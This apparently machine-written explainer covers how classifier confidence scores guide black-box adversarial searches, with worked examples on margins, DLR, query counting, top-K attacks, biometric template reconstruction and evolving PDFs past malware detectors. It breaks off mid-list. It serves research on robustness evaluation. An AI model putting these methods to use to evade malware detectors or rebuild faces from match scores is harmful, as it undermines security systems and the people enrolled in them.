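# Using classifier confidence scores to guide the search for adversarial examples against multiclass models

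## Multiclass classifiers, class scores and adversarial examples

A multiclass classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. One built for ImageNet, a large research collection of photographs, chooses among 1,000 kinds of object, while a text classifier may choose among a handful of topics. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for every class before choosing a label, and many services return some or all of those scores to the user. An attacker who wants to force a mistake can use the scores as a guide by altering the input slightly, checking whether a wrong class's score has risen, and keeping the alterations that helped.

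### From logits to a label

The last layer of the network produces one raw number per class, called a logit. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative, and means little by itself. The softmax function turns the whole set into positive numbers that sum to one. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total:

p(class k) = exp(logit k) / [exp(logit 1) + exp(logit 2) + … + exp(logit K)]

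Suppose a photograph of a cat produces logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "fox". The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The label is the class with the highest score, so the classifier returns "cat".

Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so the logits and the probabilities give the same label. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities as logits of 2, 1 and 0. An attacker who receives every probability, to enough decimal places, can still recover the gap between any two logits by taking the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For example, the natural logarithm of 0.665/0.245 is 1, which is the gap between the "cat" and "dog" logits.

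The list of numbers that a classifier returns for an input, one per class, is its score vector. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, a survey of attacks on models whose insides the attacker cannot see, use the term for probabilities and logits alike. (In work on diffusion models "score" means something unrelated, the gradient of a log-density.)

Now suppose a faint change to the photograph moves the logits to 1.7, 1.2 and 0. The probabilities become 0.559, 0.339 and 0.102. The label is still "cat", so an attacker who sees only the label learns almost nothing, while one who sees the scores learns that "dog" is now much closer. The scores can guide the search as long as they move in a way that helps the attacker choose which changes to keep, even if 0.559 is not an accurate estimate of the chance that the picture shows a cat.

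### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a set limit, so that the classifier gives it a wrong label. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, treat an image as a list of values between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and define the term by three conditions. For an original image x whose true class is y, the altered image x′ is adversarial if

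- the highest-scoring class for x′ is not y;
- the size of the change, ‖x′ − x‖, is at most ε;
- every value in x′ still lies between 0 and 1, so that x′ is a valid image.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, state the first condition slightly differently, requiring the new label to differ from the one the classifier gave the original. The two versions are equivalent when the classifier labels the original correctly, which experimenters normally ensure. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, sampled 1,000 ImageNet pictures that their target model already classified correctly, because a misclassified picture would count as a success without any perturbation.

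A norm measures the size of the attacker's change to an image, and three norms are common. An attacker might, for example, raise one value in the image by 0.3, lower another by 0.4 and leave the rest alone.

- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, here 0.4. A budget of 0.03 under this norm allows every value in the image to move, but none by more than 0.03: a value of 0.50 may end up anywhere from 0.47 to 0.53.
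- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Here that is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The L0 norm counts the values that changed, here 2. Some authors count pixels instead, so that a change to all three colours of one pixel counts once.

Shifting each of 10,000 values by 0.005 also gives an L2 norm of 0.5, but the L-infinity norm falls to 0.005 and the L0 norm rises to 10,000. This alteration would probably be invisible, whereas the first would show up as two odd specks. A budget is therefore meaningful only when the norm is known, and success rates under different norms are not directly comparable.

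All three norms are imperfect stand-ins for what people care about, which is whether a human would still see a cat. Mahmood and Rathbun list attacks that drop norms and instead recolour the image or paste a patch over part of it. Most research on images still uses norms because anyone can check them exactly.

Attacks also differ in which wrong labels count as success. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, such as "dog" or "fox" for the cat picture. A targeted attack needs a label the attacker chose beforehand, say "fox", so the attacker can't simply pursue whichever wrong class already scores highest. Targeted attacks can therefore take many more queries, where a query is one input submitted to the classifier. Guo and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with their method SimBA, which adds or subtracts simple patterns chosen at random. It needed an average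 of 1,665 queries for an untargeted success and 7,899 for a targeted one.

### What the attacker can see

How an attacker searches depends on how much of the classifier is visible. From most access to least, with the cat picture as the running case:

| Level of access | What the attacker has | What that yields for the cat picture |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge (white-box) | The architecture and all parameters | The exact effect of each pixel on each score |
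| Gray-box | Partial knowledge, such as a similar model or similar training data | An estimate of those effects |
| Full scores | The score vector for each input submitted | Cat 0.665, dog 0.245, fox 0.090 |
| Top-k scores | Only the k highest scores (here k = 1) | Cat 0.665 |
| Label only | The predicted class | Cat |

An attacker with full knowledge of the model can compute gradients, which give the direction of change to the input that lowers the true class's score fastest, so the attacker doesn't need to search by trial and error. Few outsiders have this access to a commercial model, but researchers study the case because it shows how a system performs against the strongest adversary.

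The order in the table is a convenience, because it combines what attackers know with what they can do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies these separately in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. An attacker's knowledge is white-box, gray-box or black-box, and their capabilities may include querying the model and receiving labels or confidences. An attacker who has a surrogate (a similar model used as a stand-in for the target) and also reads the target's scores belongs in two rows of the table, and some of the most efficient attacks work this way.

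The boundary between gray-box and black-box attacks varies between sources. NIST counts access to data distributed like the training data as a gray-box assumption, whereas Mahmood and Rathbun classify attacks that use the training data as black-box. When a paper calls its attack "black-box", readers may need to check what else the attacker had access to.

NIST's 2025 edition divides query-based attacks into two classes. In score-based attacks, "attackers obtain the model's confidence scores or logits". In decision-based attacks, which many papers call hard-label or label-only, they get only the predicted label. NIST has no separate class for top-k access, though real services often work that way. When Guo and colleagues tested Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, it returned only a list of top concepts with their probabilities, so they had to redefine a successful attack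 as one that removed the original top three concepts from the list.

On November 9, 2026, NIST released a draft successor to the 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026), *Adversarial Machine Learning*, for public comment until December 18. Its abstract keeps the scheme of attacker goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge, but the draft's emphasis has moved to attacks on agentic systems, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, according to the notice announcing it (NIST, 2026). Until NIST finalises the draft, the 2025 edition remains its latest final text on score-based and decision-based attacks.

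### The search loop

Nearly all score-guided attacks follow the same basic procedure, which Fu and colleagues set out as a short algorithm. The attacker submits the original input and records its scores. A generator, which differs more between methods than any other part, then proposes a changed version that stays within the perturbation budget. The attacker submits this candidate and reduces its scores to a single number, most often the margin, which is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class. If the number is lower than the best so far, the candidate becomes the new starting point. Otherwise, the attacker discards it. The loop ends when the label changes or the attacker uses up the query budget, which is the number of inputs allowed for one example.

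With invented scores for the cat picture, a very lucky run might go like this:

| Query | Cat | Dog | Fox | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.420 | Starting point |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.215 | 0.085 | 0.485 | Discard |
| 3 | 0.559 | 0.339 | 0.102 | 0.220 | Keep |
| 4 | 0.580 | 0.330 | 0.090 | 0.250 | Discard |
| 5 | 0.455 | 0.460 | 0.085 | −0.005 | Label is now "dog"; stop |

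The fourth candidate improves on the original, but the attacker discards it because the third was better. An attacker who saw only labels would have seen "cat" four times in a row and had no reason to prefer the third image to the second.

The perturbation budget limits how far the search can move from the original input. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, expresses this limit as a penalty that is zero inside the allowed region and infinite outside it. In practice, an attack can move any candidate outside the region back to its edge, as Andriushchenko and colleagues do by clipping values that have changed too much.

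A single step of the search can take many queries. Some generators first probe the classifier in several directions to estimate a gradient, and only then produce one candidate. SimBA needs fewer queries. It tries adding a pattern and, if that fails, tries subtracting it, averaging between 1.4 and 1.5 queries per update. Researchers count queries because the attacker pays for them. Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries when Guo and colleagues ran their tests, and they estimated that some earlier attacks could cost up to $150 per image. A long run of near-identical images may also attract attention.

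A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck at a point where none of its proposals helps, even though an adversarial example exists elsewhere within the perturbation budget. A failed run therefore shows only that this search found no adversarial example in that many queries, not that the classifier is safe on that image.

### Success rate and query count

The usual measures of an attack are its success rate and its query count. The success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs whose label the attack changes within both budgets. Defenders tend to focus on the inputs that the classifier still gets right. Fu and colleagues report these as a share of all inputs, which they call accuracy under attack. If a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly and an attack changes 60 of those labels, the success rate is 75% and the accuracy under attack is 20%.

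The query count is easier to misread, because authors usually average it over successful runs only. For example, two attacks might run on the same 100 images with a budget of 10,000 queries per image. Attack A succeeds on the 50 easiest images, using 500 queries on each, and fails on the rest. Attack B also uses 500 queries on each of those 50, and succeeds on 40 harder images using 4,000 queries on each. A averages 500 queries and B about 2,056, so B seems to need four times as many, but only because its average includes the harder images on which A failed.

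Counting each failure as the full 10,000 queries reverses the ranking, with A averaging 5,250 and B 2,850. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) leaves failures out of its main results and counts them as 10,000 queries in its supplement. The second method is fairer, but 10,000 is only where the experimenters stopped, and those images might have needed 11,000 queries or a million. If an attack fails on more than half of the images, its median is 10,000 regardless of how many queries the others took.

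Published comparisons are straightforward when one attack is ahead on every measure. In Guo and colleagues' untargeted tests on ResNet-50, SimBA averaged 1,665 queries with a success rate of 98.6%, while an earlier attack called Bandits-TD averaged 5,251 queries with a success rate of 80.5%. SimBA's perturbations were also smaller, with an average L2 norm of 3.98 against 5.00. Perturbation size matters because an attacker can also reduce the query count by using a larger perturbation.

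A variant of SimBA restricts the search to smooth, low-frequency patterns. In targeted attacks, it used a median of 4,854 queries, compared with 7,038 for plain SimBA. But after 60,000 queries it had still found no adversarial example for about 2.5% of the images, while plain SimBA succeeded on all of the images. The better choice depends on whether the attacker cares more about using few queries on most images or succeeding on every image.

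The median and mean query counts for a single attack can also differ widely. Plain SimBA's untargeted median was 944 queries, little more than half its mean, because a few images needed far more queries than the rest. A curve of success rate against queries avoids most of these difficulties because it shows what share of images each attack had broken within any given query budget. Guo and colleagues plot such curves, which show how much the results can depend on the target network. SimBA broke nearly every image on DenseNet-121 within 6,000 queries, while some images on Inception v3 took more than 10,000.

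## Turning a vector of class scores into one number to minimise

The single number that guides a search is called the objective. The invented run on the cat picture used the margin, but there are several alternatives, and attackers with different objectives can keep different images even when they see the same scores.

The table gives the main choices for an untargeted attack, written so that lower is better. Here p is a probability, z is a logit, y is the true class and "log" is the natural logarithm. Many papers flip the signs and maximise instead.

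| Objective | Formula |
|---|---|
| True-class probability | p(y) |
| Negative cross-entropy | log p(y) = z(y) − log [exp z(1) + … + exp z(K)] |
| Probability margin | p(y) − highest p of any other class |
| Logit margin | z(y) − highest z of any other class |
| Difference of logits ratio | logit margin ÷ (highest z − third-highest z) |

Most classifiers are trained to minimise cross-entropy, −log p(y), so an attacker tries to make it large. An attacker can also compute the logit margin without access to the logits, because differences between log-probabilities equal differences between logits. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) describes this margin as the sum of two cross-entropy objectives, one that lowers the true class's score and one that raises the score of the highest-scoring other class.

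### The true class or its lead

Suppose the classifier gives the cat picture scores of 0.50 for "cat", 0.30 for "dog" and 0.20 for "fox". The attacker tries two candidate changes. Candidate A scores (0.42, 0.29, 0.29) and candidate B scores (0.45, 0.43, 0.12).

| Objective | Original | A | B | Better candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-class probability | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.45 | A |
| Negative cross-entropy | −0.693 | −0.868 | −0.799 | A |
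| Probability margin | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.02 | B |
| Logit margin | 0.511 | 0.370 | 0.045 | B |
| Difference of logits ratio | 0.557 | 1.000 | 0.034 | B |

An attacker who looks only at the true class's probability keeps A, because "cat" fell further there. But the probability that "cat" lost in A went to "fox", which was in third place, and "cat" still leads by 0.13. In B, "dog" gained probability from both other classes and is now only 0.02 behind "cat", so B is much closer to a label change.

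The true-class probability also has no fixed value at which the label changes, whereas the margin always crosses zero at exactly that point. The label can't have changed if the probability is above 0.5, and it must have changed if the probability is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes. For a 1,000-class model, any value between 0.001 and 0.5 leaves it unclear whether the label has changed.

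Taking the logarithm of p(y) does not affect a search that only ranks candidates, because the logarithm preserves their order. It does affect attacks that estimate a gradient, because they also use the size of each change in the score.

The probability margin and the logit margin always agree on whether the label has changed, but they can rank candidates differently. Scores of (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) have a probability margin of 0.10 and a logit margin of 0.223, while scores of (0.40, 0.31, 0.29) have margins of 0.09 and 0.255. Since a smaller margin is better, the second candidate ranks higher by probability margin and the first by logit margin. Neither ranking is right in general, because scores don't measure how much more the image has to change.

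### Saturation, and what logarithms can recover

Another problem is saturation, where the softmax probabilities of a confident classifier flatten near 0 and 1. Suppose the logits are 12 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "fox". Softmax then gives "cat" a probability of 0.99965 and "dog" 0.000335. If the attacker finds a change that moves the logits to 11.9, 4.1 and 1, the gap between the top two classes shrinks from 8 to 7.8. This is progress, but the probability of "cat" falls only to 0.99957.

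Logarithms stretch the scale out again. The probability of "cat" fell by less than 0.01%, while that of "dog" rose by 22%, to 0.000410. The log of the ratio of the two probabilities recovers the gaps of 8 and 7.8.

This works only if the service returns enough digits. Rounded to three decimal places, the scores for both images are (1.000, 0.000, 0.000), so any formula gives them the same value. The logit gap would have to fall to about 7.6 before any digit changed. With two decimal places, it would have to fall to about 5.3, a third of the way to a new label, and until then the scores would not show the attacker which changes help.

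In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured how scores change along the straight line from an image to an adversarial version of it. The target class's logit rose almost linearly, so its probability followed an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first and then steep. For one objective based on probabilities, the average gradient was about 500,000 times larger at the adversarial example than at the original image, so no single step size suits both points.

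"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compared seven objectives in targeted attacks on a classifier of handwritten digits, using 1,000 test cases and full access to the network. With the logit margin, the attack always succeeded. With the probability margin, it succeeded in 44% to 74% of cases for an average target, depending on the method used to keep pixel values within the valid range. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but its perturbations were about a fifth to a quarter larger than those found with the logit margin.

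These attacks followed exact gradients, so the figures don't apply directly to a search that only compares candidates. The figures are more relevant to attacks that estimate gradients from scores, because those estimates have to be made in the same flat region. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), who introduced an early attack of this kind in *ZOO*, called the logarithm "essential" because one class so often dominates the scores.

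Saturation can destroy information even before a service rounds its scores. Carlini and Wagner examined defensive distillation, a training method meant to resist attacks, and found that it raised the average sum of the logits' absolute values to 482, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. In most cases, the probabilities of all the losing classes were then so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded them to zero. An attacker who received only the probabilities would therefore miss changes that were still visible in the logits.

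The choice of loss matters more for some models than for others. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that the success rates of gradient attacks using cross-entropy and the logit margin usually differ by a few percentage points or less. Against one defence, though, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with the logit margin. The size of the cross-entropy gradient varied by several orders of magnitude on that model, while the margin's gradient was much steadier.

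### The difference of logits ratio

Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves a classifier's labels unchanged but pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1, so a model can look robust just because its logits are large. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) demonstrated this on a published defence for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. At the original scale, almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and an attack that followed this gradient achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack far more effective.

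The logit margin avoids the rounding problem in softmax, but it still grows and shrinks with the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = −[z(y) − highest z of any other class] / [highest z − third-highest z]

The attack maximises DLR, so its sign is the reverse of the one in the tables above. Adding a constant to every logit leaves both differences in the ratio unchanged, and multiplying every logit by a positive constant scales both equally, so neither changes DLR. DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier is correct and becomes positive once another class has the highest logit.

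The denominator also gives a better score to images in which one rival class scores well above the others. Candidate A does badly in the worked example because "dog" and "fox" are tied, which makes the ratio 1, the worst possible value. An attacker using DLR would therefore choose even the original image over A, although A has the smaller margin. Rejecting A might keep the attacker from dividing effort between two rivals, or it might lose useful progress.

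Croce and Hein tested the three objectives with the same gradient method on 43 models trained to resist L-infinity attacks. Accuracy under attack, where lower means a stronger attack, averaged 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the logit margin and 48.5% with DLR. DLR was only slightly better than the logit margin on average, but it was the safer choice because the margin did up to 21 percentage points worse on individual models and never more than 5 points better. For models trained against L2 attacks, the objectives hardly differed.

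Cross-entropy's one advantage was against defences that add randomness. With these defences, the same image can get different labels on different runs, so an image that has only just crossed the boundary may cross back. Cross-entropy keeps pushing the true class's score down after the image has crossed, and it gave the best single attack on most of the randomised models that Croce and Hein tried.

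All of these tests were white-box, and a score-guided search might gain less. If the attacker can read logits and only compares candidates, multiplying all the logits by a constant never changes which candidate has the smaller margin, so DLR's scale invariance would not help. Any benefit would have to come from DLR ranking candidates higher when they have a single clear rival class.

### When the runner-up changes

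The runner-up, meaning the highest-scoring class other than the true one, can change during a search. Suppose the attacker has kept candidate B, which scores (0.45, 0.43, 0.12), and the next candidate scores (0.44, 0.13, 0.43). The margin falls from 0.02 to 0.01, so the attacker keeps the new image. But the runner-up is now "fox", and the score for "dog" has dropped from 0.43 to 0.13, losing almost all of its earlier gain.

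Following the runner-up lets the search move toward whichever wrong class turns out to be easiest to reach, which may not be the one that looked closest at the start. The drawback is that a later change can undo earlier progress. A search that accepts a change only if it lowers the margin can't return to an earlier input, but it can waste many queries.

The alternative is to choose one wrong class and stick with it. For a target class t, the targeted margin is

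highest score of any class other than t − score of t

and the attack succeeds when this falls below zero. An untargeted attacker can use it too, by trying several targets and accepting the first success. Croce and Hein compared the two approaches using DLR. On CIFAR-10, the similar 100-class CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, aiming at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes beat the untargeted version in 35 of 36 cases. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy under attack fell from 48.4% to 35.9%. On handwritten digits the untargeted version was usually better.

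That comparison somewhat favours fixed targets, because it used nine targeted runs but only five untargeted ones. Extra runs are also much cheaper for someone who has the model than for someone who pays for queries. If each run used 1,000 queries, trying nine targets could take 9,000. An attacker with a small query budget may do better to follow the runner-up class and accept some wasted steps.

### Why a chosen target is harder to reach

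In a targeted attack, the chosen class has to beat every other class, which gets harder as the number of classes grows. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.9. In a ten-class model, the other nine classes average 0.011 each. In a 1,000-class model, the other 999 average 0.0001, so a service that rounds to three decimals will often return a starting score of zero for a randomly chosen target.

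A distant target also requires a larger change to the image, even for an attacker who can see the whole model. When Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, the average L2 norm of their perturbations was 0.32 for untargeted attacks, 0.96 for an average target and 2.22 for the least likely target. When they minimised the number of altered pixels instead, the averages were 48, 410 and 5,200 pixels.

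The switching problem returns in a different form. At first the leading rival of the target is usually the true class, but once that falls, any of hundreds of other classes can take its place. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the targeted margin used queries inefficiently in their Square Attack, a random search that alters square patches of an image. They suspected that the leading rival kept changing, so that successive changes cancelled out, and they saw the effect particularly on ImageNet. They switched to cross-entropy on the target:

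−z(t) + log [exp z(1) + … + exp z(K)]

Every class contributes to the second term, so lowering the score of any strong rival class improves the objective, even if that class is not the current leader. The untargeted attacks still use the margin.

Even with the better objective, targeted attacks required many queries. With an L-infinity budget of 0.05, the targeted attack on Inception v3 succeeded on every image but averaged 4,584 queries. An untargeted attack on the same network, with less than a third of that budget, averaged 1,013 queries on its successes and failed on 5.4% of images.

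Some attackers want the target class to outscore the others by a wide margin, often because they hope the image will also fool a different model. Carlini and Wagner's objective has a setting that makes the search continue until the target's logit leads by a chosen amount. Cross-entropy suits this purpose less well. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) shows that the loss's gradient shrinks once the target is well ahead, so the lead stops growing.

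### Pushing the true class out of the top K

Many services return a list of likely labels, and moving "cat" from first place to second may not achieve much if the user still sees it. The attacker can instead try to push the true class out of the top K places, where K now means the length of the list. The objective becomes

p(y) − K-th highest p among the other classes

The margin for a given K is the correct class's score minus the Kth-highest score among the other classes, so K = 1 gives the ordinary margin. Suppose the correct class, "cat", scores 0.50, while "dog" scores 0.30, "fox" 0.12, "wolf" 0.05 and "lynx" 0.03. The ordinary margin is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. For K = 2 it is 0.50 − 0.12 = 0.38, because both "dog" and "fox" have to score higher than "cat".

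Early attacks that pushed the true label out of the top K needed full access to the model. The survey *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning* (2022) describes two, kFool and CW^k, which adapted existing gradient attacks. *TkML-AP* (Hu, Ke and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to classifiers that assign several correct labels to one picture.

Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GSBA^K*, developed a version that needs only the scores. Most score-guided searches stay within the perturbation budget and try to change the label. GSBA-K first changes the label with a perturbation that may be far too large, then shrinks it:

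1. The attacker adds 30 different patterns of faint, smooth noise to the image and queries each result. Patterns that improve the objective get positive weights and patterns that worsen it get negative ones. The weighted sum gives a direction in which to move the image.
2. The attacker repeats this until the true class leaves the top K, then uses a binary search between that image and the original to find the boundary where the attack just succeeds.
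3. At the boundary, the attacker uses more noisy queries to estimate which direction leads further into the successful region.
4. Guided by that estimate, the attacker searches along a semicircle for another boundary point closer to the original image, and returns to step 3 until the queries run out.

The targeted version tries to fill the top K places with K chosen classes, in any order. Searches guided by a simple margin, the lowest target score minus the highest non-target score, often failed to find even a starting point. This margin can improve merely because the highest-scoring non-target class has lost probability to other non-target classes, without any increase in the target scores.

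Reza and colleagues instead weight each noise pattern by the number of targets it helps times the total gain for those targets. In their example, three targets start with scores of 0.12, 0.13 and 0.10. One pattern moves them to 0.13, 0.14 and 0.11, and another to 0.11, 0.12 and 0.11. Both raise the lowest score by the same amount, but the first helps all three targets and gets a weight of 3 × 0.03 = 0.09, while the second helps only one and gets 1 × 0.01 = 0.01.

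For comparison, Square Attack was adapted to the same goals, and both methods were run on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet test cases. The table shows success rates for untargeted attacks with an L2 budget of 2 and 10,000 queries, and for targeted attacks with an L2 budget of 4 and 40,000 queries.

| K | Untargeted, Square Attack | Untargeted, GSBA-K | Targeted, Square Attack | Targeted, GSBA-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
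| 1 | 85.6% | 94.6% | 79.6% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 69.1% | 83.7% | 52.4% | 92.0% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 77.3% | 31.8% | 78.8% |
| 4 | 50.5% | 72.3% | 19.7% | 63.4% |

GSBA-K's advantage depends on having enough queries. With only 1,000 queries in the untargeted test, Square Attack was slightly ahead at every K. The targeted comparison for K above 1 is also somewhat unfair to Square Attack, because the adapted version used a kind of margin that Andriushchenko and colleagues had already found inefficient for targeted attacks. Some of the gap may therefore come from the objective rather than the search method, but probably not all of it, since GSBA-K also won clearly with a single target.

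Reza and colleagues cite commercial image-labelling services as a reason to study top-K attacks, but their experiments assume that the attacker receives the probability of every class. A service that returns only a short list would omit most target classes until they ranked near the top.

Longer lists are much harder to control. In a smaller test on 100 images, with a far looser L2 budget of 20, GSBA-K placed five chosen classes in the top five 98% of the time. Its success rate fell to 69% for ten classes and 11% for twenty.

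## Score-guided searches before 2017

Researchers ran score-guided searches against fingerprint and face recognition systems years before they tried them on deep networks. These systems store a compact summary of a person's face or fingerprint, called a template, and give each new image a match score that rises with its similarity to the template. Vendors claimed that nobody could rebuild a person's picture from a template, so some organisations treated templates as anonymous data.

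### Climbing a biometric match score

Soutar, Gilroy and Stoianov described an attack called hill climbing in a 1999 conference paper. *Hill-climbing and brute-force attacks on biometric systems* (Martinez-Diaz, Fierrez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2006) describes a version in which a program submits random templates to a fingerprint recognition system and alters them repeatedly. The program keeps an alteration only if it raises the match score, and stops once the score is high enough for the system to accept the template.

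Adler (2003), in *Sample Images can be Independently Restored from Face Recognition Templates*, did the same with faces. The attacker knows only which stored person to target, and starts from the image with the best score in a separate collection of faces. Each step tries adding or subtracting six small amounts of one eigenface, a face-shaped pattern computed from that collection, and keeps the result with the best score.

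The score rose from 0.72, which indicated two very dissimilar people, to 0.94, which indicated a very probable match, and levelled off after about 2,500 steps. Most of the visible changes were to the eyebrows, nose and mouth. The hair, ears and width of the face hardly changed, probably because the template didn't record them.

The attack worked well with eigenfaces but not with patterns that had abrupt edges. Encrypting the template would not have helped, because the attacker never reads it. Adler identified the match score as the weakness because it reveals how close a guess is, whereas a password check reveals only whether the guess is right.

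This was not yet a search for adversarial examples, because the attacker could change the picture by any amount and was trying to make it resemble the target person, not to keep it looking like the original.

### Coarser scores as a remedy

The BioAPI consortium, which wrote a common standard for biometric software, recommended in 2001 that systems return only quantised scores, which are rounded to fixed steps. Suppose a system rounds down to whole numbers and the current picture has a true score of 7.4. The attacker sees 7 until a single change adds at least 0.6. Most small improvements don't change the returned score, so the search stalls.

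Adler (2004), in *Images can be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data*, got around this by making the picture worse on purpose. Each step works as follows:

1. The attacker picks an eigenface and one quarter of the picture to change.
2. The attacker adds random noise to the diagonally opposite quarter, using repeated halving to find the smallest amount that lowers the returned score by one step. In the example, the true score is now perhaps 6.98 and the system returns 6.
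3. The attacker tries 15 different amounts of the eigenface in the chosen quarter. An improvement of only 0.05 now lifts the true score to 7.03, and the returned score goes back to 7.
4. The attacker keeps the best change and removes the noise.

The noise keeps the score just below a rounding threshold, so that even a small gain changes the rounded score. Adler tested the method on five faces with commercial face recognition software. Each run took 135,000 comparisons and about two hours on a desktop computer. For a representative face, the estimated probability that the rebuilt picture and the target showed the same person rose from 0.229 to 0.998 with almost no rounding, and to 0.978 with the coarsest rounding.

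Rounding the scores slowed the attack and made the resulting picture somewhat worse. With the coarsest steps, the picture would not have fooled a system set to accept only 1% of impostors. But rounding that coarsely also removes information that legitimate users of the score want. More recently, *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) showed that an attacker who can submit enough templates can reconstruct the stored one from accept-or-reject answers alone.

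### Evolving files past a malware detector

*Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) applied a score-guided search to two classifiers that label PDFs as malicious or benign. The search used genetic programming, which keeps a population of candidates, changes them at random and selects the better ones for the next generation.

A norm is of little use here, because a tiny change can break a file and a large one can leave its behaviour intact. Xu and colleagues therefore ran every candidate in an isolated test environment to check that it still behaved like the original. Candidates that failed got the lowest possible rating and were replaced. The search ranked the rest by the classifier's maliciousness score, preferring lower scores. Each run had a population of 48 candidates and lasted at most 20 generations, so it tested up to roughly 960 candidates.

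The search succeeded on all 500 starting files against both classifiers, PDFrate and Hidost, although Hidost's designers had built it specifically to resist evasion. On one desktop computer, the search took an average of 16 minutes per file against PDFrate and 5 minutes against Hidost. It spent most of that time checking behaviour rather than querying the classifier.

The averages depend on attacking many files together. The program saved sequences of changes that had worked and tried them on later files. It then re-ran failed searches with the enlarged collection. The attack on PDFrate took four rounds to reach 100% success. An attacker with a single file might need much longer. The experimenters ran the classifiers on their own machine, so no operator could notice and respond to the stream of similar files.

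Xu and colleagues thought that hiding the scores or adding noise to them might make their method infeasible, but doubted that this would be enough. For 388 of the 500 files, the versions that evaded Hidost also evaded PDFrate, even though the search never queried PDFrate. The versions that evaded PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two files. An attacker who cannot see a classifier's scores may therefore still succeed by searching against a different classifier that relies on similar features.

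### What more classes add

A two-class malware detector gives the search one useful number, because any change that lowers a file's malicious score raises its benign score by the same amount. When a model has 1,000 classes, a single query shows how a change affected every class's score, so the attacker can work towards many targets at once.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used the whole score vector to guide the search. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, stores the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. At each step it picks one of these images at random, mutates it and submits the result to the classifier. The new image replaces the stored image for every class on which it scores higher.

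Suppose the best images MAP-Elites has found so far for "cat", "dog" and "fox" score 0.60, 0.40 and 0.70 on their own classes. A mutated copy of the "fox" image scores 0.05 for "cat", 0.45 for "dog" and 0.50 for "fox". A search for foxes alone would discard this copy, but MAP-Elites keeps it as the new best "dog" image. Evolving images for one class at a time gave similar results but took more computation.

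The images started as random noise or simple patterns, and most ended up unrecognisable to people. In fewer than 50 generations, evolution produced images that a classifier of handwritten digits assigned to each digit with at least 99.99% confidence. High confidence was harder to reach on ImageNet. When the program mutated pixels separately, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes passed 99%. When it evolved small networks that drew regular patterns, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. The kind of change the search could propose made a large difference, as it had with Adler's eigenfaces.

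Dog and cat breeds were among the hardest classes to fool. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a network trained on so many dogs and cats might have learned to recognize them better. They also suggested that softmax makes similar classes compete. An image that resembles a Japanese spaniel will probably also resemble other spaniels, and any probability assigned to those breeds leaves less for the target.

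Unlike adversarial examples, these "fooling images" do not have to stay close to an original, so the search can move any distance into the region that the network assigns to a class. Real photographs may occupy only a small part of that region. The experiment therefore showed that a search without gradients could drive a deep network's scores very high, but not that it could change the label of a given photograph with a small perturbation.

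The experimenters also added fooling images to the training data as an extra class, then evolved new ones against the retrained network. Fifteen rounds made no difference for digits, but one round for ImageNet cut the median confidence on new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained ImageNet network may mostly have learned to detect the drawing method, because it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made in the same way into the extra class.

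### A greedy search over pixels

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, started from real photographs. They first changed one randomly chosen pixel at a time and checked only the predicted label. On CIFAR-10, with the strongest change they tried, almost 80% of the pixels tested could each change the label on their own. But that change could push a pixel far outside the valid range, so the result might not be a valid image.

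Their main method keeps pixels within range and uses the true class's probability to decide which ones to change:

1. Pick 10% of the pixels at random.
2. For each of these, submit a copy of the current image with a strong change to that pixel alone, and record the true class's probability.
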